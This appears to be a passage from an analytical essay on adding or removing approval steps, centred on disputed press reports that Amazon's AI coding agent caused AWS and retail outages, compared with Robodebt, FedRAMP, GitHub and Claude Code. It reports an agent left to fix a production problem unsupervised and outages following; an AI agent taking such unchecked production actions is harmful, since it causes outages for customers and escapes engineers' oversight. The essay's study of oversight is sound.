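Amazon is the best-known company reported to have added approvals because of AI, but Amazon and the press disagree about what happened. The dispute began when the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at its cloud division, AWS (GeekWire, *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*). A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an agent fix a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

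Amazon replied that only one AWS event had occurred, in December 2025, and that it affected one service for tracking cloud costs in one of AWS's 39 regions. It blamed a wrongly configured role, meaning the set of permissions the engineer was using, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It still introduced safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* noted that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

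The Financial Times reported that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept customers from checking out for about six hours. Based on the newspaper's reporting, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* says that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, but that somebody deleted this before the meeting where staff discussed it. CNBC reported that a senior vice president had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site.

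Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved AI, when an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and none involved code written by AI. This doesn't contradict its earlier statement, since the peer review at AWS concerned access to live systems and wasn't specific to AI. "Controlled friction" could also mean something other than a senior engineer's signature, such as a slower release or more tests.

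The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether Amazon ever had the senior sign-off rule, let alone whether it worked. If Amazon's account of the March incident is right, a rule about AI-written code might not have stopped it, because the mistake was in advice that an engineer followed. Correcting the wiki would have addressed the cause more directly. In the December event, narrower permissions would have limited the damage whether or not a colleague had approved the engineer's access.

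### Who knew what the step did?

| Case | What people knew about the step beforehand | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The department knew what its officers did, and officials had warned about the law | Inaccurate and unlawful debts |
| Outside approval of software changes | Varied from firm to firm | Slower delivery and no link with the failure rate, but no proof of cause |
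| FedRAMP | The programme considered agencies' reviews redundant | Too early to judge |
| GitHub | The company explained which access the approval protects | Unknown, and likely to vary by project |
| Amazon | Press reports mention no test of what senior engineers would catch | Unknown, and Amazon denies adding the rule |

Robodebt shows that what people in an organisation know has to reach whoever makes the decision. The department had years of experience with manual reviews, and officials had raised the need for new legislation, but the Cabinet proposal didn't explain how the department would use the income data. At GitHub, the administrator who turns the approval off can also look up what the workflows can access, so the person deciding is more likely to have the relevant information.

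FedRAMP also had a definite view of what the old step did, but anyone who calls a review redundant is predicting that the remaining checks will catch the same problems. If some providers had relied on agencies to notice weak security analyses, the two reviews were less independent than they looked. Anthropic had better evidence when it changed the default in Claude Code, because it had first measured how often people stopped dangerous commands.

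Amazon, by contrast, added an approval after an outage, and a company that does this also needs to know what the approver would catch. If a senior engineer has to approve every AI-assisted change but can't spot the kind of mistake that caused the outage, the approval delays changes without preventing a similar outage.

### Harmless removals rarely make the news

We can't estimate from these cases how often it is safe to remove an approval. A company that drops a useless signature and has no trouble afterwards has little reason to write about it, while a government scheme that raises unlawful debts gets a public inquiry. Suppose 1,000 organisations each remove an approval and ten of them suffer serious harm. If all ten harmful cases and 1% of the harmless ones become public, about half of the publicly known removals will have caused serious harm, although only 1% of all removals did.

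Some harm may also go unnoticed, which would make removals look safer than they are. If the manager was the only person comparing invoices with delivery records, a company that removes the approval may pay false invoices for years and sincerely report that nothing went wrong. Announcements of new policies have a similar bias, because companies and agencies usually publish them at the start, when they can describe the time they expect to save but not the errors that may follow.

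Hindsight also affects the evidence on whether people knew the risks beforehand. The Royal Commission could search years of government documents for warnings about Robodebt. When a company removes an approval step and no visible harm follows, nobody searches its files, so nobody finds the warnings that turned out to be wrong. Ignored warnings will therefore seem more specific to bad removals than they are.

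FedRAMP's change could eventually provide better evidence, because providers are adopting the same rules at different times. Researchers could compare each provider's security incidents before and after it switched with those of providers that hadn't switched yet. Better-run providers may switch first, so the comparison would have to account for their earlier records. Serious incidents may also be too rare for the comparison to detect a difference.
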